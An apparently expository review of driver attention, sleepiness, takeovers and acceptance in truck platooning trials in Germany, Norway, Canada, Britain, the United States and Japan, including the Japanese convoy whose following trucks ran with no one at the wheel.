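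The trial did little to test the lead driver's veto, because the permit from Bavaria's interior ministry already ruled out platooning in many of the situations where a careful lead driver might refuse it. The trucks had to separate at motorway interchanges, before roadworks, at accident sites, in very dense traffic and on gradients steeper than 4 per cent, and they could not platoon on a wet road at all. The researchers also told each pair to stay close together and to couple again whenever possible. The drivers knew one another and said in interviews that this made trust easy, but they were unsure whether they would trust a stranger or a novice. Outside the trial, where the driver of any equipped truck might ask to join, a lead driver would have more reason to refuse and less information to decide with.

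### Where the drivers looked

Castritius, Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving*, recorded the drivers' eye movements with camera glasses. In May and June 2018, each driver first made two reference runs alone in an ordinary truck, on the same motorway during a normal shift. After the training, pairs of drivers left Munich at about 6 p.m., drove the 145 kilometres to Nuremberg, rested for half an hour, swapped positions and drove back. The team completed 33 of the 40 planned platoon runs. Illness, weather or traffic prevented the rest.

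The researchers sorted the drivers' gaze into three areas: the road ahead, the display and the side mirrors. For steady driving, they used a few minutes from the middle of each run, well away from any coupling or decoupling. For changes of control, they used the 30 seconds after each change began.

| Situation | Share of gaze on the road ahead | Share on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | about 90% | 6% |
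| Follower driver, steady platooning | about 90% | 5% |
| Lead driver, steady platooning | about 75% | 15% |
| Follower driver, coupling | 70% | 27% |
| Follower driver, decoupling | 55% | 42% |

The follower drivers did not look away from the road more when the truck was driving itself, at least over these distances, although the team had expected them to. But they may have known less about the traffic, because a follower driver looking straight ahead sees mostly the back of a trailer. Before the trial, some drivers had dreaded staring at this "white wall" all the way to Nuremberg. Eye-tracking can't show how much they understood of what was happening beyond the trailer.

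Unexpectedly, the lead drivers looked at the road significantly less than when they drove alone. The evidence is thin, because technical faults and cancelled runs left complete data for only six of the ten drivers. The increase in their gaze on the display was not statistically significant, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from just below zero to 31 per cent. An interval that wide means the six differed greatly. Some probably looked at the display little more than they would normally glance at the speedometer, and one or two who watched it constantly could have produced much of the average increase.

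### Lost attention or useful monitoring

Castritius and colleagues consider two interpretations of the lead drivers' glances. The first is that platooning distracted the lead driver, who had the best view of the road and on whom both trucks depended. A lead driver who looks at a display 15 per cent of the time will see some brake lights later than one who looks at it 6 per cent of the time.

On the second reading, the lead drivers were doing an unwritten part of their job. At 15 metres, the driver's-side mirror showed only a sliver of the truck behind, so the display was the only good source of information about whether that truck was still coupled and how far back it was. The researchers therefore doubt that the lead drivers' situation awareness had fallen. The drivers may have given up some knowledge of the road ahead to gain knowledge of the road behind, which a driver leading two trucks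 also needs.

The interviews support the second reading. One driver said leading differed little from ordinary driving, apart from the thought that "there is someone else with me that I have to look after". Another complained of always having to worry whether the follower was still there. Most of the drivers found leading slightly more demanding than following or driving alone. Drivers who have trained together and will swap places at Nuremberg may feel more concern for each other than a driver would for an unknown truck behind.

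Still, watching the truck behind is useful only if the lead driver can act on the information, by calling off the platoon, braking more gently or delaying a lane change. Most of the time, the number on the display must have confirmed that the automation was holding 15 metres, which gave the driver nothing to act on. A constantly changing number also tends to draw the eye whether or not it matters. No lead driver drove without the display, so the trial can't show whether drivers looked because the information was useful or because the changing number drew their eye.

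Castritius and colleagues defend the drivers by noting that people in an earlier car simulator looked at the centre of the road for only about 75 per cent of the time while driving manually. Their own data provide a stronger comparison, because the same truck drivers on the same motorway looked ahead for about 90 per cent of the time when nobody was following them.

### When both drivers look down

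Drivers looked at the display most when the trucks were coupling or decoupling. In the first two seconds of a decoupling, they were looking at it in 60 to 80 per cent of the recorded cases, and then in about 40 per cent for the rest of the first 20 seconds. The share was similar at the start of a coupling but fell to about 20 per cent within five to ten seconds. Follower drivers had good reason to look during a decoupling, because they had to find out why the platoon had ended and take back control of the truck. Lead drivers looked at the display in much the same pattern, although the decoupling required no action from them.

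The researchers warn that if both drivers look at their displays at once, the whole platoon is "practically blindfolded". They could not observe this directly because they recorded only one of the two drivers on each run. If each driver looks at the display 40 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are looking down for roughly 16 per cent of the time, or about three of the 20 seconds. In the first two seconds, the chance that both are looking down at a given moment would be between 36 and 64 per cent.

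Deutsche Bahn reports that the longer glances away from traffic during takeovers lasted no more than two seconds on average. At 80 km/h a truck covers 44 metres in that time, nearly the whole distance the lead truck kept from the vehicle ahead. Radar still measured that distance, and an emergency system could brake both trucks to a standstill, so the greater danger is a hazard that the sensors handle badly. Drivers named broken-down vehicles on the hard shoulder as one hazard, and a lead driver has to see them early to move over in time.

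Unplanned decouplings are often caused by something in the traffic. When a car cuts into the gap, the platoon dissolves and both displays light up, which gives the drivers a reason to look away from the road when they most need to watch it. Planned decouplings before an interchange are less worrying because both drivers expect them. The eye-tracking results combine planned and unplanned decouplings.

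The results also rest on a minority of the events. The team identified 495 couplings and decouplings, discarded 211 because the recordings were poor and 118 because they lasted less than 30 seconds, and analysed the remaining 166. The comparison between coupling and decoupling involved only six or seven drivers in each position. The difference was still significant for follower drivers but narrowly missed significance for lead drivers.

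### Sleepiness over two hours

The drivers rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale before and after each run. Ratings rose by about the same amount whether a driver led, followed or drove alone, and they stayed low. The drivers' highest average rating, recorded after reference runs, was 5.5, near the middle of the scale. Castritius and colleagues consider this in line with the Swedish simulator experiment, in which only full automation, which left truck drivers nothing to do, made them significantly sleepier than manual driving did. EDDI's drivers had to supervise with their hands on the wheel.

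Ratings taken at the end of a run can miss earlier sleepiness, so the researchers also asked drivers about low points during the run. Eight drivers remembered at least one while following, and seven while leading. Sleepiness at these low points averaged about 4 in either position, compared with 5.8 on the reference runs. But the worst in each platoon position reached 7, the level Castritius and colleagues consider critical for road safety, even on a two-hour run with a researcher in the passenger seat.

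People are also poor judges of their own sleepiness. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports three experiments in which people made about three to eight times as many slow rolling eye movements, a sign of drifting towards sleep, when supervising a self-driving vehicle as when driving manually. The EDDI team also used a more objective measure, the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Slow theta waves become more common as a person gets drowsy, and faster beta waves are associated with concentration. Deutsche Bahn reports no systematic difference in these waves between leading, following and driving alone.

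With only ten drivers, the EEG study could have missed a modest effect, but its result fits a larger experiment on a test track. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2023) studied 23 adults and found more sleepiness at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching, than at Level 2 or in manual driving. Having to supervise may keep people awake for a while. If so, EDDI's drivers might have been less alert if their employer had let them read or rest.

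Frequent interruptions to platooning probably helped too. On an average run, the trucks drove only 73 of the 145 kilometres as a platoon, which takes about 55 minutes at 80 km/h. Runs had six platooning phases on average, so a typical phase lasted about nine minutes, and none exceeded half an hour. The drivers doubted that the results would hold over longer periods. One said that a working day of eight or nine hours would "definitely be different". Another had deliberately concentrated in the rear truck because the system was still immature, and this reason for concentrating would weaken as the system improved.

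### How often drivers had to take over

The partners called the trial a technical success. MAN Truck & Bus's press release on the results, *Platooning in the logistics industry*, reports that the system ran smoothly 98 per cent of the time over some 35,000 kilometres. Drivers had to intervene only once every 2,000 kilometres, much less often than the partners had expected.

That figure counts only the times a driver overrode the automation. It leaves out the far more frequent decouplings, after each of which the driver of the following truck had to take over. Each run between Munich and Nuremberg had four planned decouplings, two that the system carried out as a precaution because of communication problems, and on average less than one caused by a cut-in. Over 2,000 kilometres, or about 14 runs, that amounts to some 55 planned decouplings and 28 caused by communication problems, compared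 with one override.

One override in 2,000 kilometres suggests that, on dry roads in light evening and night traffic, drivers rarely saw the automation do something they had to correct. Two unplanned handovers per run suggest that the system still needed a capable driver within reach of the controls. To remove that driver, an operator would have to find out what the truck should do each time the radio link drops. The 98 per cent figure excludes bad weather, since wet roads alone ruled out about a quarter of the runs in an unusually dry year.

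After taking back control, the drivers kept following at less than the legal minimum of 50 metres in a quarter of the drives, for 12 minutes on average. At 80 km/h that is 16 kilometres of close following without the automatic braking that makes it safe. Deutsche Bahn suspects that the drivers had got used to the short gap, and proposes extra training and a distance warning. The report gives no statistical test, and it notes that many German truck drivers follow too closely anyway. Zhang's drivers in the Dutch simulator let the gap grow after taking over, but they had spent only minutes in the platoon, whereas EDDI's drivers had spent months getting used to it.

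### What the drivers came to think

The drivers' view of the short gap changed most. On a scale from −2 (fully disagree) to 2 (fully agree), their average agreement that the 15-metre gap scared them fell from 0.7 before the trial to −1.4 after it. They also came to see platooning as easier to use, safer and more useful to themselves. Their view of its wider benefits, such as saving fuel, did not change. They had doubted the fuel savings from the start, and the trial measured savings of only 3 to 4 per cent in the rear truck and 1.3 per cent in the lead truck.

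Drivers reported 15 critical situations during the test runs, most of them cut-ins, which they rated as unpleasant but not dangerous. Cars cut in less often at 15 metres than at 21, and some drivers now wanted an even shorter gap, one of them as short as 12 metres. A shorter gap helps keep cars out, but it also hides more of the road and leaves the follower driver less time if the automation fails. None of the ten drivers had experienced a serious failure, so they had learned to trust the system in the conditions where it worked best. Castritius and colleagues acknowledge in the acceptance study that failures or bad weather would probably have lowered the ratings.

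Seven of the ten drivers said they would use the system if they had access to it, two were undecided and one said no. Deutsche Bahn's summary gives the number willing as nine, which may include the undecided drivers. The driver who said no did not want a computer to guide him in the rear truck, and when he drove the lead truck, he disliked having to wait for his colleague. A better display would not have resolved these objections, because they were about losing authority.

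The researchers also asked the drivers how stressful it would be to lead a truck with nobody in it, compared with pulling an ordinary trailer. The average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 (no additional stress) to 10, but the answers varied widely and the drivers had never tried this arrangement. A lead driver might look back less often with no colleague to worry about, or more often because nobody in the second truck would notice a problem.

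### Changing what the lead driver sees

Castritius and colleagues propose moving the platoon information to a head-up display on the windscreen, near the driver's line of sight. They would also show the gap on an analogue scale instead of as a changing number, so that a driver could judge it at a glance, and perhaps extend the mirrors to show more of the truck behind. Drivers would then spend less time looking away from the road, but they would not necessarily pay more attention to traffic. Heikoop's participants talked less about traffic while doing a memory task, even though their eyes were free.

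Other researchers have tried giving lead drivers more information. *Design of Human-Machine Interface for Truck Platooning Using Driving Simulator* presents a display for the driver of a manned truck followed by unmanned ones. It shows camera images in place of mirrors, along with a bird's-eye view of the surrounding traffic. Drivers in the simulator changed lanes effectively with it, and they accepted it more readily when it included the bird's-eye view. Unlike EDDI's distance reading, the display helps the lead driver make a decision, because it shows whether the lane beside the whole platoon is free.

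*In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) reports an experimental test of a display for follower drivers much like EDDI's. Fifty people sat in a moving simulator, 10 metres behind an automated vehicle at 80 km/h. On three of their six runs, the display showed whether the platoon was connected and the distance in metres to the vehicle ahead. On every run, that vehicle eventually braked, the connection broke, and the participant had to respond.

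Without the display, participants intervened 80 per cent more often while the platoon was working normally, so the display evidently reassured them. It did not make them significantly quicker to brake in the emergency. They crashed in 56 of 145 runs with the display and in 32 of 148 without it. Hager and colleagues found that this difference was not significant after allowing for the order of the runs and differences between participants. The result offers no sign that knowing the distance helps a driver in an emergency, though it doesn't prove that the display caused crashes. The participants were ordinary licence holders on a straight road. Nobody tracked their eyes, so it is unclear whether those who crashed had been looking at the display.

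A simpler remedy would be to ask less of the lead driver. Castritius and colleagues suggest that lead drivers might take less interest in the truck behind under cooperative adaptive cruise control, which lets a truck follow without the lead driver's approval. Nobody has tested this yet, and the lead driver would lose the power to refuse a follower. To use that power, a driver has to look for information about the follower.

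## Trials on rural and winter roads in Norway and Alberta

EDDI's trucks had to separate on gradients steeper than 4 per cent and could not platoon on wet roads. Two other trials tested platoons on such roads. In autumn 2020, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration sent three trucks along 380 kilometres of narrow, hilly road in northern Norway. In January 2022, a Canadian team ran two trucks between Calgary and Edmonton in temperatures as low as −27 °C. Three drivers took part in Norway and nine in Canada, which is too few for reliable averages but enough to show which roads and weather make drivers step in.

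### Three trucks on a road full of bends

The Norwegian platoon had three Scania trucks with semi-trailers. The first two weighed 41 tonnes each and the last 27.5 tonnes, a difference that mattered on hills. Log and colleagues explain that the team deliberately chose a difficult route. Bends with a radius below 250 metres made up about a tenth of it, and 6 per cent of it had gradients steeper than 7 per cent. The route also had 23 tunnels, with carriageways as narrow as 5.5 metres, whereas two heavy vehicles need about 8.5 metres to pass each other comfortably.

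The automation controlled speed but not steering, which made this a Level 1 platoon. The gaps were 40 to 60 metres at 80 km/h because Norwegian law forbids tailgating. The trucks could have exchanged braking signals by radio, but the project had no permit, so each truck relied on its own sensors. The drivers kept in touch by voice radio, and each had a passenger to talk to. Escort cars accompanied the platoon. The lead driver worked the pedals himself for most of the route because he wanted more control over his speed downhill.

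### What made the drivers step in

Log and colleagues filmed the drivers' hands and feet and analysed six hours of driving. The driver of the middle truck intervened about 400 times, or 1.1 times a minute on average, and the driver of the last truck about 180 times, or 0.5 times a minute. The lead driver, who was mostly driving manually, used his controls 3.7 times a minute.

These rates overstate how often the automation failed, because the count seems to include gear changes and new speed settings as well as braking. The follower drivers used their pedals most when the platoon was pulling onto or off the road, and next most when it had to slow for a junction or slow traffic. *Driver acceptance of truck platooning* (Eitrheim, Log and colleagues, 2023) reports that one driver, apparently the one in the last truck, remembered intervening only twice on the first day. He evidently did not count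 changing the speed setting as an intervention.

Sharp bends caused the most alarming behaviour. The sensors faced forward, so they could not detect the trailer ahead in a tight bend. The following truck then accelerated as if the road were clear, towards a set speed that was often higher than the lead truck's because the follower drivers needed some margin for catching up. When the sensors detected the trailer again, it was much too close, and the truck braked hard. This surprised the drivers at first. Later they held a foot over the brake before a bend, switched the automation off, or cut the corner slightly to keep the trailer in view.

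The lead driver realised that the truck behind was more likely to keep him in view if he took the sharpest bends more slowly than he needed to, so he chose his speed partly to suit its sensors. The automation kept a time gap, so the trucks drew closer together as they slowed down, which reduced the angle between them on a bend. On a bend with a radius of 40 metres, a trailer 30 metres ahead is about 22 degrees to one side, compared with about 11 degrees at 15 metres.

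On steep climbs, the lead driver changed gear by hand, while the following drivers mostly relied on their automatic gearboxes, which changed at worse moments. The following trucks fell behind and then sped up to close the gap. On one climb, the last truck was in too high a gear and had to change down twice in a row to avoid stalling, while the other two pulled away. Its driver let this happen because he wanted to see what the system would do.

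On descents, each truck braked more harshly than the one ahead of it, and the driver of the light truck at the back had the roughest ride. The drivers called this the yo-yo effect. It is the string instability that radio links are meant to prevent, and the trucks' different weights made it worse. The automation worked the pedals, but the last driver had to correct it by continually adjusting his speed setting. "If I play with the speed, all the time, I can make it smoother," he said.

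The drivers also disagreed about the gap. On hills, the lead driver wanted the following drivers to use the longest setting in case he had to brake suddenly. They preferred a steady gap of about two seconds, which they set with buttons on their own steering wheels. The lead driver could ask for more room over the radio but could not impose it.

In the tunnels, the main difficulty was oncoming trucks. The lead truck and the oncoming one had to slow down and squeeze past each other, often with their outer wheels over the edge line and their roofs close to the curving tunnel wall. The follower drivers usually kept a foot over the pedals. Sometimes the platoon slowed to below 15 km/h, the automation's minimum speed. The automation then gave a warning and returned speed control to the drivers during one of the hardest manoeuvres on the route.

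The follower drivers also had a poor view of the road ahead. A gap of 2.5 seconds is 56 metres at 80 km/h but only 21 metres at 30 km/h, so the trailer ahead hid more of the tunnel as the trucks slowed. "I cannot see who is coming towards us," one follower driver complained. By then, all three drivers had switched off their lane-keeping aids, which kept warning them about lines that a truck could hardly avoid touching on such a narrow road.

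The platoon met winter weather only in the last quarter of an hour, when sleet and snow fell on a mountain pass. The lead driver switched off his adaptive cruise control because he feared that if he braked, the second truck would close up and the third would have to brake even harder. The driver of the middle truck also took over his own speed control, but the driver of the last truck left the automation on. All three drivers were experienced, yet they made different decisions, and nobody had the authority to decide for the whole platoon. The automation would also switch itself off when it detected a slippery surface, leaving the driver to control the speed until the grip returned.

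### Why the Norwegian drivers lost enthusiasm

Eitrheim and colleagues gave the three drivers the questionnaire that Castritius and colleagues had developed for EDDI, which used a scale from −2 to 2. The drivers' average ratings of how useful platooning would be to them personally fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 before the trial to between −0.2 and 0 afterwards. Two drivers had expected platooning to make driving safer, and both ended up undecided. Only one still intended to use such a system if he had the chance, and he was less sure than before.

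Experience had the opposite effect in EDDI. The German trucks steered themselves on a motorway, and their drivers had 20 hours of test driving and then up to three weeks of commercial runs to get used to the system. The Norwegian drivers had only two days, during which they had to steer and anticipate every bend and crest where the system might perform poorly. One said he found no benefit beyond ordinary adaptive cruise control, but all three thought platooning might be worthwhile on highways.

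The drivers became more comfortable with the system during the trial, though they do not seem to have concluded that they wanted it. One had said beforehand, "I don't trust the technology, I trust myself," but grew more trusting over the first day. The scores that two drivers gave for usefulness and satisfaction during their breaks mostly rose, though one of them gave lower scores after a stretch with especially difficult bends and hills. The researchers discarded the remaining driver's scores because he had begun to choose the middle answer every time.

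The lead driver trusted the automation to stop the truck behind from running into him, but he was anxious about sitting in a following truck himself. He tried it for about 20 minutes at nightfall on a difficult stretch, found it stressful and refused to swap places again. The Dutch research organisation TNO's *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (2023), which assesses another platooning trial, also reports slightly higher acceptance in the leading truck than in the trailing one. EDDI's drivers had no clear preference. A plan in which drivers take turns to lead and follow would have to allow for drivers who will only lead or only follow.

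### Platooning in the Canadian winter

The Canadian trial used two heavy trucks with Level 2 automation, which controlled both speed and steering. They carried commercial loads along Highway 2, a major road in Alberta, and platooned only on the 234 kilometres outside the two cities. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* covers 41 trips, 28 of them planned as platoon runs, with the time gap between the trucks set at 3 to 5 seconds.

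At 95 km/h, a 3-second gap is 79 metres, but the actual gaps were longer. The Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial* (2022), a study of the drivers' experience, reports that later measurements showed the 3-second and 5-second settings produced gaps of 4 and 6 seconds, or about 106 and 158 metres. A follower driver at that distance has a good view of the road. The job is closer to driving an ordinary truck with Level 2 automation than to following a trailer at 15 metres, as EDDI's drivers did.

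On average, the trucks platooned for 60.7 per cent of the driving time on the permitted stretch. The road surface made little difference to the average, which was 59.0 per cent on roads partly covered by snow, 59.9 per cent on dry roads, 62.5 per cent on wet ones and 66.1 per cent where there was ice or snow on the shoulder. Individual trips varied far more, with one trip on a dry road at 4 per cent and the best, on a wet road, at 96 per cent.

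The average may be somewhat too high, because the engineers appear to have left out one trip on a wet road. The Alberta Motor Transport Association reports that the trucks platooned for only two and a quarter minutes on that trip, less than 2 per cent of a two-hour drive, but the lowest figure in the engineers' results for wet roads is 40.7 per cent.

Other vehicles cut in more often when the gap was longer, at a rate of 1.6 times an hour at the 3-second setting and 5 times an hour at the 5-second setting. After each cut-in, the following truck dropped back and then had to speed up once the other vehicle had left. During these episodes it used an average of 20.6 per cent more fuel than the lead truck. Drivers also complained that it braked harshly when a vehicle cut in close.

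Hills disturbed the gap, as in Norway, but less severely. The average difference between the set gap and the actual one was 0.55 seconds on flat road, 0.79 seconds downhill and 0.81 seconds uphill. The following truck used 5.8 per cent less fuel than the lead truck over five trips on a flat section, but 10.7 per cent more over five trips on a hilly section.

### Why nobody could measure passive fatigue

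The Canadian driver study was originally about passive fatigue. Researchers at the University of Alberta wanted 20 drivers to make the same journey with ordinary cruise control, with Level 2 automation but no platoon, and in a platoon, both as leader and as follower. The comparison would have separated the effect of automation from the effect of following another truck, which the Swedish simulator experiment could not do.

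Test drives in October and November 2021 exposed problems with the system's reliability, and the organisers replaced the six months of data collection due to start in February 2022 with three weeks in January. Fifteen drivers had volunteered by the end of December, but only nine took part, and the haulage company assigned them to trips according to its own needs. Only two drivers completed a run with Level 2 automation and no platoon, so the central comparison was impossible.

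Moreover, the system was too unreliable for its drivers to be at much risk of fatigue from inactivity. On one return trip, platooning disengaged 33 times in about 33 minutes. The log records a reason for only five of these, steering mismatches or poor lane markings. The platoon runs also took place by day, partly because the drivers' long hours ruled out a second round trip at night, and drivers are less likely to become drowsy by day.

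The Alberta Motor Transport Association draws no conclusions about how automation or platooning affected the drivers. The trial neither supports nor contradicts the Swedish finding that full automation makes truck drivers sleepier.

### A second person in the cab

After the test drives, the drivers said they had not had enough training, and the organisers put an instructor in every cab. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it affected what the researchers were trying to measure. Conversation makes a drive less monotonous, and drivers tend to concentrate when someone is judging their driving. An instructor may also point out hazards or warnings the driver would otherwise miss.

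The researchers expected the instructors to have made the drivers more vigilant but could not tell by how much, because no driver made the trip alone. The instructors may also have distracted the drivers, since the researchers list the presence of an observer among the possible causes of distraction. To measure the instructors' effect, they would have had to send the same drivers along the same route with and without an instructor.

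Drivers in road trials often have company. In Norway, the passengers were there partly to make conversation, and a researcher rode with EDDI's drivers. In a commercial platoon, the follower driver would normally be alone, perhaps at night and on a familiar route. The low sleepiness ratings from these trials are therefore probably closer to a best case than to an ordinary working day.

Replacing the observer with a camera would not fully solve this. The Canadian trucks had cameras facing the driver, and the drivers found them intrusive and worried about how their driving would look to others. People who know someone may review the recording might also stay more alert than usual, at least until they get used to the camera.

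### Sleepiness, workload and trust in Alberta

The drivers rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale before leaving Calgary and again in Edmonton. Seven of the nine never gave a rating above 3, which means they felt alert. One driver gave a 7 before a trip, probably after a bad night's sleep. Another gave several ratings between 4 and 6, perhaps because he normally started work in the afternoon but had to arrive by about 8:30 a.m. for the trial. The researchers did not collect ratings at the end of the return journey, when the drivers had been working longest.

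On a workload questionnaire with six parts, only distraction changed significantly. Six drivers rated it an average of 0.83 points higher after the return trip than after the outward one. Their minds may have wandered as the novelty wore off, or they may have become preoccupied with the system itself. The researchers could not tell which, and had only a limited number of trips without automation for comparison.

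Between their first and last platoon sessions, drivers felt more familiar with the system but rated it as less understandable and predictable. Neither change was statistically significant. If the decline in these ratings was real, drivers may have been responding sensibly to a system that kept disengaging, and their trust may have become more accurate as it fell.

The drivers also took tests on a tablet before and after the working day. In the reaction test, a box moved left or right and the driver had to press the button on that side. A light appeared first, sometimes on the correct side and sometimes on the wrong one. A misleading light slowed the drivers in the morning, and slowed them by an average of 0.035 seconds more in the evening. This result came from only seven drivers and was not statistically significant. Accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent.

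The slowing could have come from a long day rather than from platooning, or it could be chance. The researchers extracted 65 measures from the tablet tests, treated any result with a p-value below 0.1 as worth reporting and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If they compared all 65, they should have expected six or seven such results by chance, more than the three they reported.

The drivers also wore headbands that recorded brain activity, and cameras on the dashboard tracked their eyes. Their pupils shrank between sunrise and midday and grew again towards evening as the daylight changed, which hid any change due to tiredness. The researchers looked at recordings from around 15 cut-ins and saw no change in the drivers' pupils or brain waves. Truck drivers deal with cut-ins every day, so a strong reaction would have been surprising, but visually inspecting several minutes of recordings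 could easily miss a brief reaction. The main achievement was getting the equipment to work for hours in a moving truck, so a larger study could use it.

### Two drivers who hardly used the system

The researchers looked separately at two drivers, Driver B and Driver C, whose trucks barely platooned on their first day. Driver B was the youngest and least experienced of the nine and had said before the trial that he was very worried about driving in bad weather. On his first trip, with snow on part of the road, he used the automation for about eight minutes and platooned for four. He also drove the return trip with the 33 disengagements.

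Driver B rated the effort of paying attention at 10, the highest possible score, across all his trips, while the other drivers averaged 5.3. He gave the system the lowest possible scores for usefulness and satisfaction. It is hard to say how much of this was due to his temperament and how much to his introduction to the system. The researchers thought the snow was probably the main reason for the short first run.

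Driver C, by contrast, had ordinary trust and workload scores and rated the system as useful and satisfying. Yet he platooned for only three minutes on his first trip and two on his second. One trip was on a dry road and the other on a wet road with light snow. He had noticed that the steering pulled to the right, which may have made him reluctant to use the system. A driver who approves of platooning in a questionnaire may therefore still avoid it in a particular truck on a particular day. On later days, both men used the system about as much as their colleagues did, so a one-day trial would have given a misleading picture of them.

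Drivers could also call off an entire journey. On 29 January, a truckers' protest caused heavy traffic on the highway, and the two drivers working that day used their right to leave dangerous road conditions. They returned to Calgary before the halfway point. One of them reported much more distraction than drivers usually did on platoon runs, probably because he was checking his communication devices.

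### Controls that took the drivers' eyes off the road

Some of the demands on the Canadian drivers came from the design of the cab. The button that switched on the automation was behind the steering wheel, so drivers had to look away from the road and around the wheel to find it. They worried that the haulage company's monitoring system would record them as distracted while they searched.

The system also gave drivers poor feedback. After a driver pressed the button, the spoken confirmation came late, so it was briefly unclear who was in control. SARTRE's engineers had divided their handover into stages to prevent this uncertainty. When a driver changed the set speed, the truck gave no immediate visual, audible or physical sign that it had accepted the change. The small steering wheel movements that kept the truck centred in its lane also caught the driver's eye.

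The drivers also complained about the effect on surrounding traffic. Truck drivers usually slow down slightly by lifting off the accelerator, but the automation used the brakes, which lit the brake lights every time. The drivers feared that vehicles behind would stop taking the lights seriously or react unpredictably. Most of the problems remained after software updates, and the drivers' opinions did not improve.

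Drivers on this route were also frustrated because they were paid by the kilometre and lost time and income whenever they waited for the other truck to load or be repaired. The lead driver also had to hold the speed down to 95 km/h so that the follower could catch up after other vehicles cut in. Leading well therefore cost the lead driver money, and a better display would not change that incentive.

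### Drivers in Britain and on Interstate 10

HelmUK's drivers travelled more than 19,000 kilometres over 58 days on the M5 and M6 motorways. Their workload increased very little, which is encouraging, but they too had frequent breaks from platooning. National Highways calculates that the trucks platooned for only 53.5 per cent of their driving time, mainly because of junctions. EDDI's trucks platooned for about half of each run and Alberta's for about 60 per cent, so none of these trials shows what happens to a driver who follows another truck for hours without interruption.

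HelmUK also compared platooning with ordinary use of the same trucks. The gap between trucks never fell below 0.8 seconds while they were platooning, but it sometimes did when drivers used adaptive cruise control or drove manually. Measures such as the frequency of harsh braking also suggested that platooning was safer overall. However, some of the automatic emergency braking was unwelcome and could have endangered vehicles behind. The HelmUK team reviewed more than 4,000 events and referred four to National Highways for further examination.

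Drivers had a lot of help in achieving those results, including training, an approved list of junctions and a daily safety review. For commercial use, National Highways recommends that the system automatically widen the gaps before unsuitable junctions and that drivers not have to coordinate by voice. Both changes would leave drivers with less to remember and less to do.

An American project would have come closest to measuring alertness over a long period. *FHWA Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2*, an outline from California's transport department (Caltrans), describes a plan to run up to three trucks in a platoon, and a fourth separately for comparison, every week for 50 weeks on Interstate 10. Researchers were to collect data on driver behaviour, vehicle control and fuel use. A year of observations could have shown whether drivers became complacent as they got used to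 the system, and the separate truck would have provided the comparison that was largely missing in Alberta.

The test never took place because the researchers and Volvo, which made the trucks, could not agree on a workable way to control the engine and brakes, according to Caltrans' *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2023). Volvo rejected an earlier project's method on safety grounds. With the method Volvo preferred, any use of the main brakes disabled automatic engine control, and the driver had to switch it on again. In a platoon that brakes for every cut-in, the driver would have had to do this constantly. The team spent a year looking for a solution before the Federal Highway Administration stopped the project, which ended in February 2023 with detailed test plans but no results on drivers.

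## Japan's convoy with automated following trucks

The trials described so far kept a driver at the wheel of every truck, but Japan's government wanted to do without drivers in the following trucks. The country has too few truck drivers, many are aging, and haulage firms find it hardest to staff the long night runs between Tokyo and Osaka. In August 2016 the transport ministry (MLIT) and the economy ministry (METI) began developing a convoy of three trucks in which one person would drive the first and the other two would follow with nobody at the wheel. They hired the trading company Toyota Tsusho to run the project. METI's final evaluation, *高度な自動走行・MaaS 等の社会実装に向けた研究開発・実証事業 技術評価報告書* (2021), puts the cost of the truck platooning work at about 3.75 billion yen over five years, which includes work on a parallel system with a driver in every cab.

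### Sixty kilometres with empty driver's seats

In January 2019, the trucks moved from the test track to a 15-kilometre stretch of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, west of Tokyo. Drivers still sat in the following trucks. In the first month, pedestrians walked between the trucks in service areas and the following trucks weaved slightly in crosswinds, according to a review of Japan's automated driving projects that MLIT published in April 2021. From June 2019, the team used about 140 kilometres of the expressway, including its tunnels.

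On 22 February 2021, three trucks drove the 15-kilometre stretch twice in each direction with no one in the driver's seats of the two following trucks. They travelled at up to 80 km/h with gaps of about 9 metres, too short for a person in the second truck to brake in time. According to MLIT's press release *高速道路におけるトラックの後続車無人隊列走行技術を実現しました* (2021), experienced safety attendants rode in the passenger seats of the following trucks.

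The trucks completed the run without an accident or a fault. But the demonstration covered only 60 kilometres, and a system that failed on average once every 20 kilometres would still complete that distance without a failure about one time in twenty. The 41,000 kilometres that the convoy drove on the expressway between 2019 and 2021 are stronger evidence, but nearly all of them were driven with a driver in every truck.

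### Towing without a tow bar

Japan's truck makers did not expect trucks that could drive themselves on expressways until about 2030. To remove drivers from the following trucks sooner, they needed another legal basis. Hiroshi Ogawa, a Hino Motors engineer speaking for the manufacturers, told an MLIT committee that Japan was considering whether the radio link between trucks could count as "electronic towing", which would make the following trucks something like trailers (*トラック隊列走行への取り組み*, 2019). Seven months later, his *トラック隊列走行の状況と課題* (2019) still put the unclear status of such a convoy first among the obstacles to a commercial service.

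MLIT built its technical requirements on this idea. Its basic design document, *電子牽引による後続無人隊列走行システム 基本設計書* (2019), defines the followers as towed vehicles, not automated vehicles. They cannot drive independently while coupled. The lead driver is fully responsible for driving the convoy safely, including the checks before it moves off or changes lanes. ENSEMBLE's specification, by contrast, did not make the lead driver responsible for the operational safety of the trucks behind.

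The trial organisers also applied the idea of towing to licensing, and let only people with a towing licence drive the lead truck. MLIT later called this requirement an obstacle to wider use. The ministry also wanted the trucks to carry recorders that would show whether the driver or the system had caused an accident, so it evidently did not think that naming a responsible driver would settle every case. In April 2021 it still listed applying the road traffic and vehicle laws to platoons as unfinished work. The trucks had been designed and tested on the premise of electronic towing, but Japan had not yet worked out the rules for a commercial service.

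### What the lead driver could see

The convoy was 54 metres long, so the lead truck's mirrors could not show the whole length of the trucks behind on the tightest bends of Japan's expressways, which have a radius of 200 metres. MLIT therefore required monitors in the lead cab that show the areas beside and behind the convoy as though it were a single vehicle. The monitors had to stay on from coupling to decoupling. The following trucks also had to report their gap, sideways offset from the lead truck, fuel level, temperatures and faults, and any vehicle or obstacle between the trucks.

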